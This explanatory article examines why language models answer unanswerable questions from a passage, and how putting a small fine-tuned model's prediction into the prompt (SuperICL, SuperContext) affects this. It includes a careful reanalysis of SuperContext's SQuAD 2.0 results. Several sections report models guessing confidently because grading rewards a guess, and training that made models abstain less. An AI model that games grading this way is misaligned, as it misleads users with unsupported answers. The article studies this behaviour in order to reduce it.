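# Putting a Small Model's Predictions in a Large Language Model's Prompt to Reduce Hallucination on Unanswerable Questions

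## What is an unanswerable question, and why do language models answer it anyway?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People often give these models a passage from a document, such as a manual or an encyclopedia, and ask a question about it. A good model usually finds the answer if the passage contains it. If the passage does not, the model should decline to answer, but it often gives a definite answer anyway. In this setting, a hallucination is a definite answer that the passage does not support.

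One proposed remedy uses a second, much smaller model. Engineers train the small model on the task, run it on the question first, and add its prediction to the large model's prompt as a hint. Yang and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 under the name SuperContext. To evaluate the remedy, readers need some background on how researchers score replies to unanswerable questions and why large models answer them.

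### Unanswerable in what sense?

An unanswerable question, or no-answer question, is one whose answer is not in the passage supplied with it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives an example from an article on the US Endangered Species Act. One paragraph lists conservation measures, including the Migratory Bird Conservation Act (1929), a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act (1940). A reader can tell from the paragraph which whales the treaty protected, but cannot answer "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" because the paragraph does not include the name. The right response to an unanswerable question is an abstention, a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know" or an agreed symbol like "?".

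The question is unanswerable only when paired with this paragraph, because the treaty has a name and a different document would include it. Researchers also use "unanswerable" for two other situations, which call for different solutions.

Sometimes there is no passage and the model lacks the knowledge to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and asked it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. This usually happens with rare facts. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on rare and invented concepts, the less often a concept occurs in the training text, the more likely a model is to make something up about it.

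In other cases nobody could answer the question, even with a better search engine, because it rests on a false premise or has no settled answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) gathered candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable.

Real questions are harder to sort into these types. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions from two existing datasets and found a mix of failed retrieval, ill-formed questions and false premises. The whale paragraph's other example question, "Which laws faced significant opposition?", is also borderline. It comes close to having a false premise, since the paragraph reports that the laws met little opposition.

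The main subject here is questions whose supplied passage lacks the answer. Anyone can check whether such a question is correctly labelled unanswerable by reading the passage. However, a large model may have learned the missing fact in training and answer correctly without the passage. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that leading models of the time correctly answered 35–62% of questions whose supplied text was insufficient. They count these answers as successes, whereas a strict passage-based test would count them as failures. The strict test is the right one for someone who needs every answer to come from a specific document, such as a contract.

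### Large models, small models and confidence

A large language model is generative, which means it can output any text. A discriminative model chooses from a fixed set of options, such as two labels or the spans (stretches of consecutive words) in a passage. The small discriminative models discussed here have at most a few hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while large language models have billions or more.

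Engineers usually make a small model of this kind by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on general text and training it further on solved examples of one task. A typical example is deepset's *roberta-base for QA*. The company started with RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, and went through the training set twice. The set contained questions paired with passages, and some of the questions were unanswerable. The resulting model returns either a span of the passage or no answer. A model fine-tuned this way may do much worse on out-of-distribution data, which differs in source or kind from its training data.

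In prompting, the user writes instructions into the model's input, sometimes with solved examples, without changing the model's parameters. The solved examples are called in-context examples. A "16-shot" prompt contains sixteen of them, and a "zero-shot" prompt contains none.

A discriminative model gives each option a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the option it picks. For instance, the reading systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained whenever it exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set for each system using a separate batch of questions.

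A model's confidence is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its answers at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. But if half of all questions are unanswerable, a model that assigns every question a 50% chance of being unanswerable is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding which ones to decline. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures separately from calibration how well the probabilities rank answerable questions above unanswerable ones, because adjusting a threshold cannot repair a bad ranking.

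### SQuAD 2.0 and its scores

The standard test of how systems handle unanswerable questions is SQuAD 2.0, the second version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The first version contained only answerable questions, so a system could do well by picking the span that looked most related to the question, without checking that the text supported it. Rajpurkar and colleagues designed the second version to discourage this.

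Crowdworkers each received an article from the first version of the dataset. For every paragraph, they wrote up to five questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention people, places or things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, the whale paragraph contains "Bald Eagle Protection Act", a plausible wrong answer to a question asking for the name of a treaty. Workers were shown the existing answerable questions as examples, and the instructions explained how to make one unanswerable by changing a detail. A question about what decentralization is according to the United Nations Development Programme could become one about what it is according to the local government.

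| Split | Questions | Unanswerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33.4% |
| Development | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50.1% |
| Test | 8,862 | 4,332 | 48.9% |

Most published comparisons use the development set. A third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with half in the development and test sets, because Rajpurkar and colleagues dropped articles without unanswerable questions from those two sets. A model that has learned the training proportions will therefore lean somewhat towards answering, and the researchers suspected that this was why tuning the threshold helped.

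The main score is exact match (EM), the share of all questions on which the output matches a reference answer, ignoring minor differences such as capitalization. On an unanswerable question, only an abstention counts as a match. Researchers also report F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, except on unanswerable questions, where an abstention gets full credit and any other output gets none.

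EM splits into two parts. No-answer accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains. Has-answer accuracy is the share of answerable questions on which it gives the right answer. The results that deepset published for its small model on the development set show how they fit together:

- no-answer accuracy is 81.8%, or 4,863 of 5,945
- has-answer accuracy is 77.9%, or 4,620 of 5,928
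- EM is 79.9%, or 9,483 of 11,873

The answerable and unanswerable halves are almost the same size, so EM is nearly the average of the two accuracies. If a system gains ten points on one and loses ten on the other, EM hardly changes. A program that abstains on everything scores 100% on unanswerable questions, 0% on answerable ones and 50.1% overall. Has-answer accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from over-abstention (declining a question that the passage does answer), although a user would want to tell them apart.

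When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 development questions labeled unanswerable, they found that 7 were answerable. A perfect reader would answer those questions and be marked wrong, so its no-answer accuracy would be about 93%, give or take several points because the sample is small. Human answers, combined by majority vote, reached an EM of 86.3% on the development set.

### Grading that rewards a guess

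The best-known explanation for why models answer when they could abstain comes from Kalai and colleagues, who compare the model to a student taking an exam. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever *p* is above zero.

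A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average by answering. This is better than saying "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Almost no prominent test penalizes wrong answers this way. Of ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues took from popular leaderboards, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little.

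In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each factual question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a one-point penalty. Subtracting each score from the corresponding accuracy shows that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. Most users would probably prefer the model that abstains, but it would score ten points lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

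Benchmark scores shape a model only when developers act on them, either by choosing which version to release or, more directly, by using the benchmark as training material. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model that trains on it by trial and error gets no reward for a reply without the right number, even if the reply declines to answer. Human ratings used in training may also discourage models from declining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

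There is some direct evidence that rewards matter. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that two models given extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts on questions where they should have abstained. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead rewarded an admission of uncertainty as highly as a correct answer. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before this training, then abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, many of which are about obscure subjects. Accuracy on the questions it still attempted rose from 22% to 40%, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong.

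The exam analogy doesn't fit SQuAD 2.0 well, because the benchmark gives full credit for abstaining on an unanswerable question. A model that maximized its SQuAD score would abstain whenever the question was more likely to be unanswerable than its best answer was to be right. The pressure to answer must therefore come from the rest of the model's training, so the argument is less direct for questions about a passage than for questions about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues do extend it to models that look things up, because the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search doesn't find a confident answer.

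Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation. They argue that a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, must always continue the text and has no internal means of detecting that it lacks grounds for a claim, so only an outside check can stop hallucination. This seems too strong, because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and the Qwen result would be hard to explain if the model had no usable signal of its own uncertainty. Their doubt about the quality of that signal deserves more weight. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment.

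Models also don't reliably follow incentives stated in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of small open models on factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% should then have increased abstention further, but lowered it by less than one percentage point. The four frontier models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, yet with penalties of three and nine points for a wrong answer, all four would have scored better by never answering. Rewards in training may well have taught models to guess, but describing a better reward in the prompt won't necessarily make them stop.

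### Passages that look as if they contain the answer

The passage also helps explain why models answer these questions. A search system usually picks it by looking for text on the same topic as the question, so a passage can rank highly without containing the answer. Engineers call such a passage a hard negative. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about the Western Bloc paired with a passage about the Eastern Bloc.

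Such near misses are much harder for systems than randomly chosen unanswerable questions. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried reached an F1 of 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0. When they replaced the handwritten unanswerable questions with ordinary questions from other paragraphs of the same article, a system of the same design reached 83.0. When a system answered an unanswerable question, its output exactly matched the plausible wrong answer about half the time. People who made the same mistake gave the plausible answer 46% of the time.

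Those systems were from 2018, but larger models still have the problem. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well when the text was sufficient to answer the question, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. It can also be hard to judge whether a text is sufficient. If the text places Ali in Paris and the question asks which country Ali is in, Joren and colleagues call the text insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

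*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models answer unanswerable questions partly out of habit, and not only because they misread the text. The study paired real search queries with the most similar paragraph that did not answer them. With a plain zero-shot prompt, the 11-billion-parameter model Flan-T5 scored an F1 of 5.7 at recognizing these queries as unanswerable, but it scored 85.6 when the prompt told it what to reply if the answer was missing. On SQuAD 2.0, the same change raised the score from 37.3 to 91.5. The model's internal activity often indicated that the answer was missing even when it gave one. However, the extra instruction lowered exact match on answerable questions by about seven points on average across the models and datasets tested.

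## How is a small model's output put into a large model's prompt?

A small model's prediction gives the large model information about whether a particular passage contains the answer, because the prediction changes from one question to the next. An instruction to abstain when the answer is missing, like the one Slobodkin and colleagues added, is the same for every question, so it can make the large model more cautious in general but gives no information about the particular passage. Because the prediction is added to the prompt as a line of text, the method works even with a large model whose parameters are secret.

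### SuperICL

*Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024; first posted in May 2023) describes an early version of the method, called SuperICL, short for Super In-Context Learning. It dealt with text classification, in which a model picks a label from a short list. SuperICL was meant to get around the limited room in a prompt, which at the time usually held 16 or 32 solved examples, while a training set may contain thousands. Fine-tuning can use the whole set, but users could rarely fine-tune the largest models, which were too big for common hardware and often had private parameters. A small model can learn from all the examples and pass on some of what it learned through the prompt.

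The procedure has six steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on the full training set. The main experiments used RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of the RoBERTa-base model described earlier, with 355 million parameters.
2. Draw some solved examples at random from the same training set (32 in the main experiments).
3. Run the small model on each example and record its label and confidence.
4. Write each example into the prompt as four items: the text, the small model's label, its confidence and the correct label.
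5. Run the small model on the test item, and add the item to the end of the prompt with the small model's label and confidence.
6. Let the large model supply the one item still missing, the final label.

These examples include the small model's mistakes, unlike ordinary in-context examples. Xu and colleagues print a prompt for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. In the first solved example, RoBERTa-large labeled a pair "equivalent" with a confidence of 0.51, but the correct label was "not_equivalent". In the second, it was right with a confidence of 0.98. From enough examples like these, a large model could learn that the small model's low-confidence predictions are less reliable.

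The test item in the same prompt pairs two sentences about the trials of Lee Boyd Malvo and John Allen Muhammad. In one, Muhammad will be a witness at Malvo's hearing, and in the other, Malvo will be a witness at Muhammad's. RoBERTa-large labeled them equivalent with a confidence of 0.82, but the large model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answered "not_equivalent". When the large model's final answer differs from the hint, as it does here, this is called an override. After an override, SuperICL can optionally send the large model a second request for an explanation. The explanation here was that the sentences were about different people, which is roughly right, although they actually differ because the two men swap roles.

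The solved examples come from the data used to fine-tune the small model, which is a weakness of this design. The small model has already seen their correct labels, so it will probably be more accurate and more confident on them than on new text. The prompt then makes the small model look more reliable than it is. Engineers could avoid this by keeping a few dozen examples out of the fine-tuning for use in the prompt.

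SuperICL averaged 89.9 on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English classification tests, compared with 88.7 for RoBERTa-large alone and 81.3 for text-davinci-003 with ordinary in-context examples. The small model alone thus achieved most of the improvement over the large one. The combination is slower than either model alone because the small model has to run before the large one. Xu and colleagues tested only classification and suggested question answering for later work.

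### SuperContext

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-Context Learners*, applied the same idea to out-of-distribution data and to unanswerable questions. They assume that fine-tuning teaches a small model how to do a task, while a large model has broad knowledge from its much larger training text. A test item from an unfamiliar source may require both. For example, they fine-tuned ELECTRA-large, a small model with 334 million parameters, on the sentiment dataset SST-2, then tested it together with a large model on reviews from sites such as Yelp and Amazon.

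Their algorithm for classification comes down to four operations:

```
M′   = Finetune(M, X)
l, c = Predict(M′, e)
P    = Concatenate(R, e, l, c)
O    = Inference(L, P)
```

Engineers fine-tune a small model *M* on training data *X* once per task to produce *M′*, and this is the only step that involves training. *M′* takes a test item *e* and returns a predicted label *l* with a confidence *c*. The program combines the task instruction *R* with *e*, *l* and *c* into a prompt *P*, and the large model *L* generates an output *O* from it.

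This algorithm contains no solved examples, so the method works zero-shot. Yang and colleagues ran it zero-shot with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and estimate that the prompt was about 30 times shorter than one with 16 examples. Llama2-7B-chat, a smaller open model, followed instructions less reliably, so they also gave it 16 examples, each with its own hint. They write each example as *x*, *r*, *y*, where *x* is the question, *r* is the hint and *y* is the answer. The paper describes *r* somewhat loosely, as both the small model's output and a request for an explanation. Yang (2024) separates the two in seminar slides with the same title as the paper, using *r* for the knowledge supplied by the small model and *s* for an optional prompt asking for an interpretation.

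Leaving out the examples lowers accuracy, because the large model then has no record of when the small model is wrong and has to accept its stated confidence as given. Xu and colleagues tested SuperICL with and without examples on three tasks. On the sentence-pair task, accuracy was 86.0% with examples and 83.6% without them, compared with 83.1% for RoBERTa-large alone. On the other two tasks, removing the examples eliminated most or all of the small gain over RoBERTa-large. Newer large models may need examples less, since text-davinci-003 also received no written instruction explaining the task.

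Before the large model gives its final label, the optional interpretation prompt asks it to rate how much the small model's prediction influenced it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and to name the word or phrase that mattered most. When the prompt contains solved examples, it can also ask which of them were influential. Because SuperContext requests this explanation before the label, the explanation can change the label, whereas SuperICL requests one only afterward. With ChatGPT, the average score on the 15 out-of-distribution datasets was 78.8 with the interpretation prompt and 80.1 without it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra request may have overloaded the model. They also warn that the explanations may be hallucinated. The same caution should apply to the influence ratings, which nobody has checked against what actually changed the model's answers.

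### How a reading model returns "no answer"

In classification, the small model's output is already a label with a probability. Questions about a passage are harder because the possible answers are spans of the passage, and "no answer" is not a span. For SQuAD 2.0, Yang and colleagues replaced ELECTRA-large with RoBERTa-large. They do not say how RoBERTa-large indicated that a question had no answer, but there is a standard way to do this.

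It comes from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, which introduced the model that RoBERTa builds on. The model reads the question and passage as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A special marker that stands for no word comes first. The model converts each token *i* into a list of numbers, or vector, *T*ᵢ, and converts the marker into a vector *C*. Fine-tuning adds two more vectors, *S* for the start of an answer and *E* for the end. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results (their dot product, written with a dot) gives a single number, which serves as a score:

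```
score of the span from token i to token j:  s(i, j) = S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ,  with j ≥ i
score of "no answer":                       s_null  = S·C + E·C

give the best span if  max s(i, j) > s_null + τ
otherwise abstain
```

During training, the answer to an unanswerable question is labeled as starting and ending at the marker, so the model learns to point to the marker when nothing in the passage fits. Devlin and colleagues chose the threshold *τ* (tau) that gave the best F1 on the development set. A higher *τ* makes the model abstain more often, which can only raise no-answer accuracy and lower has-answer accuracy.

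An invented example shows the calculation. The passage is: "The Harrow Street library opened in 1931. Edith Marlow designed its reading room, and the city added a children's wing in 1964." The question is "Who designed the children's wing?" As Rajpurkar and colleagues required for SQuAD 2.0, the passage contains a plausible wrong answer, Edith Marlow. Suppose the small model produces these scores:

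| Candidate | Start score | End score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 3.2 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| "Edith Marlow" | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| "the city" | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The null score is 2.6 higher than the best span's score, so the model abstains when *τ* is zero. It would answer "Edith Marlow" only if *τ* were below −2.6.

Engineers who use existing code should check whether raising its threshold makes abstention more or less common. Hugging Face's *utils qa* script (2020) subtracts the best span's score from the null score and abstains if the difference exceeds a threshold, which is zero by default. Raising that threshold makes abstention less common, the opposite of raising *τ*.

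Small reading models accept only a few hundred tokens at a time, so the software splits a long passage into overlapping pieces and runs the model on each. Most pieces will not contain the answer even when the passage does, and their null scores should be high. The Hugging Face script therefore uses the lowest null score among the pieces, so one piece with a likely answer can prevent an abstention.

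*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) used a different method. It trained a separate classifier to predict directly whether a question is answerable, alongside the part that selects spans, and added the two training errors together. Its large model reached an EM of 86.5% on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, compared with 79.0% for the large version of BERT, though RoBERTa was also trained on much more text. RoBERTa models can use the marker method too. *Few-Shot Upsampling for Protest Size Detection* (2021) used it with a RoBERTa model on SQuAD 2.0 and reached an EM of 74%, without trying to match the best systems. We therefore can't tell from the name "RoBERTa-large" which method produced the SuperContext hints.

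### From scores to a confidence

Scores such as 6.1 and 3.5 have no fixed scale, so they would mean little to a large model. The usual conversion to probabilities is the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. For an abstention, this gives

```
P(no answer) = e^(s_null) / (sum of e^score over all the candidates, including "no answer")
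```

The result depends on which candidates the sum includes. If it includes only "no answer" and the best span, the library example gives 1/(1 + e^−2.6), or 0.93. Adding "the city" lowers it to 0.92. The Hugging Face script keeps at most the 20 highest-scoring candidates.

*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) used a related calculation for an earlier reading model. It added an extra position for "no answer" after the last word and applied softmax separately to the start scores and the end scores. The probability of no answer was the product of the two probabilities at the extra position. Multiplying them is equivalent to applying one softmax to every pair of start and end positions, including impossible pairs in which the answer ends before it starts. The same scores can therefore give somewhat different confidences under the two formulas,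 so a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other. The extra position also had a single learned score for every question, whereas BERT's null score depends on the question and passage.

Even if a reading model wasn't trained to abstain, its span probabilities can give some indication that an answer is unreliable. Hugging Face's tutorial *Fast tokenizers in the QA pipeline* splits a long document in two and asks a model which software libraries support a certain product. The model finds the answer with a probability of 0.97 in the half that contains it. In the other half, its best span is the document's title, with a probability of 0.34. A program could treat the lower number as a warning, although a wrong answer of the right type would probably have scored higher than a title.

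None of these formulas guarantees good calibration. Before putting the resulting numbers in a prompt, engineers would need to compare them with the model's accuracy on questions it was not trained on, ideally from the same source as the questions it will get in use.

### What the published prompts contain

The general description of SuperContext includes both a prediction and a confidence, but the prompts that Yang and colleagues print vary considerably by task. The table compares two of them with the SuperICL prompt for sentence pairs.

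| | SuperICL, sentence pairs | SuperContext, sentiment | SuperContext, SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | None | Label the sentence positive or negative | Copy the shortest span that best answers the question |
| Stated source of the hint | RoBERTa-Large | A 334-million-parameter model fine-tuned on sentiment data | None |
| Form of the hint | A label | A label | "A potential answer" |
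| Confidence included | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explanation | After the label, for overrides only | Before the label, optional | Before the answer |

The sentiment prompt includes the small model's prediction and confidence, where the prediction came from, and what the small model was trained to do. It instructs the large model to use the prediction "as a reference to aid your judgment". In the example shown, the sentence is "Rich veins of funny stuff in this movie", the prediction is positive and the confidence is 0.967. The prompt for judging grammar has the same layout.

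The SQuAD 2.0 prompt starts with a long general message about being helpful and safe, including a request not to share false information when the model doesn't know the answer. The next instructions are to think step by step, explain the reasoning and put the answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. If the answer is not in the passage, the output must be exactly "?", and the prompt describes this as very important. The hint comes after the passage and question and is introduced only by the words "Here's a potential answer to the question".

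The prompt doesn't indicate whether the potential answer came from a fine-tuned model, an earlier attempt by the large model or a random guess. Its wording is also the same whether the small model was almost certain or nearly undecided. Asking for reasoning does give the large model a chance to check the hint against the passage. The paper's overview diagram shows the same difference between tasks, with the large model receiving a prediction and confidence in classification but only answers in question answering.

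As printed, the experiment on unanswerable questions did not test the effect of including the small model's confidence in the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared prompts with and without it only on classification tasks. Those results can't show whether the confidence would help a large model decide when to abstain on SQuAD 2.0, where a hint can be any span in the passage or "no answer".

The paper prints the SQuAD 2.0 prompt only in Llama 2's format, so the exact prompt used with ChatGPT, which produced the best-known result, is uncertain. The paper also doesn't specify what the hint contained when the small model found no answer. "?" would be the natural choice because the prompt already defines that symbol, but the Hugging Face script returns an empty string in such cases. If a program copied that string directly into the prompt, the potential answer would be blank, and the large model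 could treat it as a missing hint rather than a prediction that the question is unanswerable.

### One question in three prompts

The three versions of the library question prompt below show what each addition contributes. All three contain the same passage, question and instruction to output "?" if the answer is missing. The wording of the third is invented, following the pattern of the sentiment prompt.

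| Version | Text added after the question | Did Yang and colleagues test this kind of prompt on SQuAD 2.0? |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Nothing | Yes |
| Hint only | Here's a potential answer to the question: "?" | Yes, if "?" was how they wrote "no answer" |
| Hint with confidence | A model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 predicts "?". Model's confidence: 0.93 | No |

Without a hint, the large model has to identify that Edith Marlow designed the reading room, not the children's wing. If it answers with the only designer in the passage, it will hallucinate "Edith Marlow".

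The second version could lead the large model to reconsider its answer. In the published test, adding hints of this kind raised ChatGPT's no-answer accuracy from 32% to 55%. However, the wording is awkward for an abstention, because it presents "?" as a potential answer when the small model has predicted that there isn't one. The hint would also be the same if the small model's confidence were 0.55. If the passage did name the wing's designer and the small model had narrowly missed it, nothing in the hint would indicate that the large model could safely override it.

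The third version makes that distinction. At a confidence of 0.93, a well-calibrated small model would be wrong about one abstention in fourteen, so the large model should need clear evidence in the passage before it answers. At 0.55, the small model would be wrong almost half the time, so a reasonably direct statement in the passage should be enough. Neither paper tested whether a large model would use the number this way on unanswerable questions, since Xu and colleagues did not study question answering and Yang and colleagues left the confidence out.

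The third version adds both a confidence number and the source of the hint, so comparing it with the second would not isolate the effect of the number. A large model might follow the hint more often when it is attributed to "a model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0" than when no source is given, whatever the confidence. A fair comparison would keep the description of the small model in both prompts and remove only the confidence from one.

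## How much did the method improve replies to unanswerable questions?

Yang and colleagues tested SuperContext on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. With ChatGPT, the hint raised no-answer accuracy from 32.35% to 54.65% but lowered has-answer accuracy from 79.35% to 60.71%. Exact match rose from 55.82% to 57.68%. About half of the gain on unanswerable questions may come from replies that were in the wrong format.

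### The experiment

The small model was RoBERTa-large. The large models were Llama2-7B-chat, which has 7 billion parameters, and gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a version of ChatGPT that Yang and colleagues chose because it accepts long prompts. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero so that repeated runs would give nearly the same output.

The training and development questions in SQuAD 2.0 come from the same source, so the small model was tested on passages and questions similar to those it was trained on. In the classification tests, Yang and colleagues deliberately used out-of-distribution data instead. The small model's hints would probably be less accurate on a company's own documents.

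ChatGPT received the hint zero-shot, and Llama received it along with 16 in-context examples. Yang and colleagues compared these two systems with several others:

- Each large model alone, with no hint and no examples.
- Each large model with 16 examples from the training set.
- ChatGPT with examples chosen to resemble the test question. A small model called MiniLM converted the training examples into vectors, and a program grouped similar ones together and picked the most relevant. The paper calls this "cluster+filter".
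- Two versions of Llama fine-tuned on the task for 1.2 epochs, or slightly more than one pass through the training set.

The paper calls the two fine-tuned versions "single-turn" and "multi-turn" without explaining the terms. *llama squad*, a public code repository for fine-tuning Llama models on SQuAD 2.0, uses the same terms and an almost identical prompt. In that repository, the model answers straight away in the single-turn version, but in the multi-turn version it first states whether the passage contains enough information and then answers.

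The prompt required the large models to reply in JSON, so the results include two extra columns. "Valid JSON" is the share of replies that a program could read as JSON, and "valid EM" is exact match among those replies only. The table gives all the published results, in percent.

| System | Valid JSON | EM | Valid EM | No-answer accuracy | Has-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.97 | 55.82 | 54.76 | 32.35 | 79.35 |
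| ChatGPT, 16 examples | 99.49 | 44.69 | 44.52 | 13.22 | 76.25 |
| ChatGPT, retrieved examples | 94.47 | 49.31 | 48.81 | 24.22 | 74.48 |
| ChatGPT with hint (SuperContext) | 85.18 | 57.68 | 57.81 | 54.65 | 60.71 |
| Llama | 40.09 | 46.48 | 40.13 | 3.72 | 31.87 |
| Llama, 16 examples | 28.50 | 37.56 | 5.32 | 58.99 | 6.08 |
| Llama with hint and 16 examples (SuperContext) | 41.73 | 47.91 | 43.27 | 63.65 | 32.12 |
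| Llama, fine-tuned, multi-turn | 96.40 | 25.70 | 26.66 | 10.47 | 40.16 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, single-turn | 97.17 | 47.22 | 48.60 | 39.44 | 55.02 |

There is no row for RoBERTa-large alone, although it produced the hints.

### The published gain for ChatGPT

ChatGPT got credit for abstaining on about 3,249 of the 5,945 unanswerable questions with the hint and 1,923 without it, a gain of 1,326. It answered about 3,599 of the 5,928 answerable questions correctly with the hint and 4,704 without it, a loss of 1,105. The net gain is 221 questions out of 11,873. Whether a user should accept this tradeoff depends on how much worse a hallucination is than a missing answer.

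With this many questions, sampling error is small. Even if we treat the two runs as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference in EM is about 1.3 points, less than the gain of 1.86. But this margin doesn't measure how much the result depends on the wording of the prompt. For SQuAD 2.0, the paper prints only the prompt that includes the hint. That prompt emphasizes outputting "?" when the answer is missing, an emphasis that does not appear in the *llama squad* version. If the prompt without the hint also lacked this emphasis, some of the extra abstentions could be due to the stronger instruction. Slobodkin and colleagues found that instructions about missing answers can have very large effects on this dataset.

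ChatGPT received the hint without examples, so the fairer baseline is ChatGPT without examples, at 32.35%. Yang and colleagues instead emphasize the difference between 54.65% with the hint and 13.22% with 16 examples. This makes the improvement look almost twice as large, because the examples made ChatGPT much worse at abstaining. The reason isn't obvious. A third of the training questions are unanswerable, so 16 random examples would usually include about five abstentions. The examples did teach ChatGPT the format, since 99.49% of its replies were valid JSON.

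The paper also states that SuperContext beat both sets of in-context examples "in terms of all metrics", but its table shows this only for EM, valid EM and no-answer accuracy. ChatGPT's has-answer accuracy was 60.71% with SuperContext, 74.48% with retrieved examples and 76.25% with 16 examples. Its share of valid JSON was also lowest with SuperContext. The paper similarly claims that SuperContext beat multi-turn fine-tuning on all metrics, but this is false for valid JSON, and the comparison is between ChatGPT and a fine-tuned version of the much weaker Llama.

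### Replies that were not valid JSON

With the hint, the share of ChatGPT's replies that were not valid JSON rose from about 3% to 15%. The paper does not explain how the scoring program treated these replies. The rest of this analysis is inferred from the published table and has not been checked against the code.

Multiplying the share of valid JSON by valid EM gives the share of all questions with a reply that was both well formed and correct. Subtracting this from EM leaves the questions marked correct despite a malformed reply. For ChatGPT with the hint, the calculation is:

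```
well formed and correct:           0.8518 × 57.81 = 49.24
malformed but marked correct:      57.68 − 49.24  =  8.44
all malformed replies:             100 − 85.18    = 14.82
share of malformed marked correct: 8.44 / 14.82   = 57%
```

The next table repeats this for every system. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of all questions.

| System | Malformed | Well formed and correct | Malformed but marked correct | Share of malformed marked correct |
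|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.03 | 53.10 | 2.72 | 90% |
| ChatGPT, 16 examples | 0.51 | 44.29 | 0.40 | 78% |
| ChatGPT, retrieved examples | 5.53 | 46.11 | 3.20 | 58% |
| ChatGPT with hint | 14.82 | 49.24 | 8.44 | 57% |
| Llama | 59.91 | 16.09 | 30.39 | 51% |
| Llama, 16 examples | 71.50 | 1.52 | 36.04 | 50% |
| Llama with hint and 16 examples | 58.27 | 18.06 | 29.85 | 51% |
| Llama, fine-tuned, multi-turn | 3.60 | 25.70 | 0.00 | 0% |
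| Llama, fine-tuned, single-turn | 2.83 | 47.22 | 0.00 | 0% |

In the three Llama rows without fine-tuning, the program marked about half of the malformed replies correct. Half of the questions are unanswerable, so we would expect this if Llama broke the format about equally often on both types of question and the program counted every malformed reply as "no answer". This could easily happen by accident, because SQuAD 2.0 records the right output for an unanswerable question as an empty string. If a program finds no JSON and returns an empty string, the reply gets the same score as an abstention.

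Alternatively, the program may have searched malformed replies for an answer. This is hard to believe for Llama with 16 examples, because only 5% of its well-formed replies were correct and its malformed replies would have had to be correct ten times as often.

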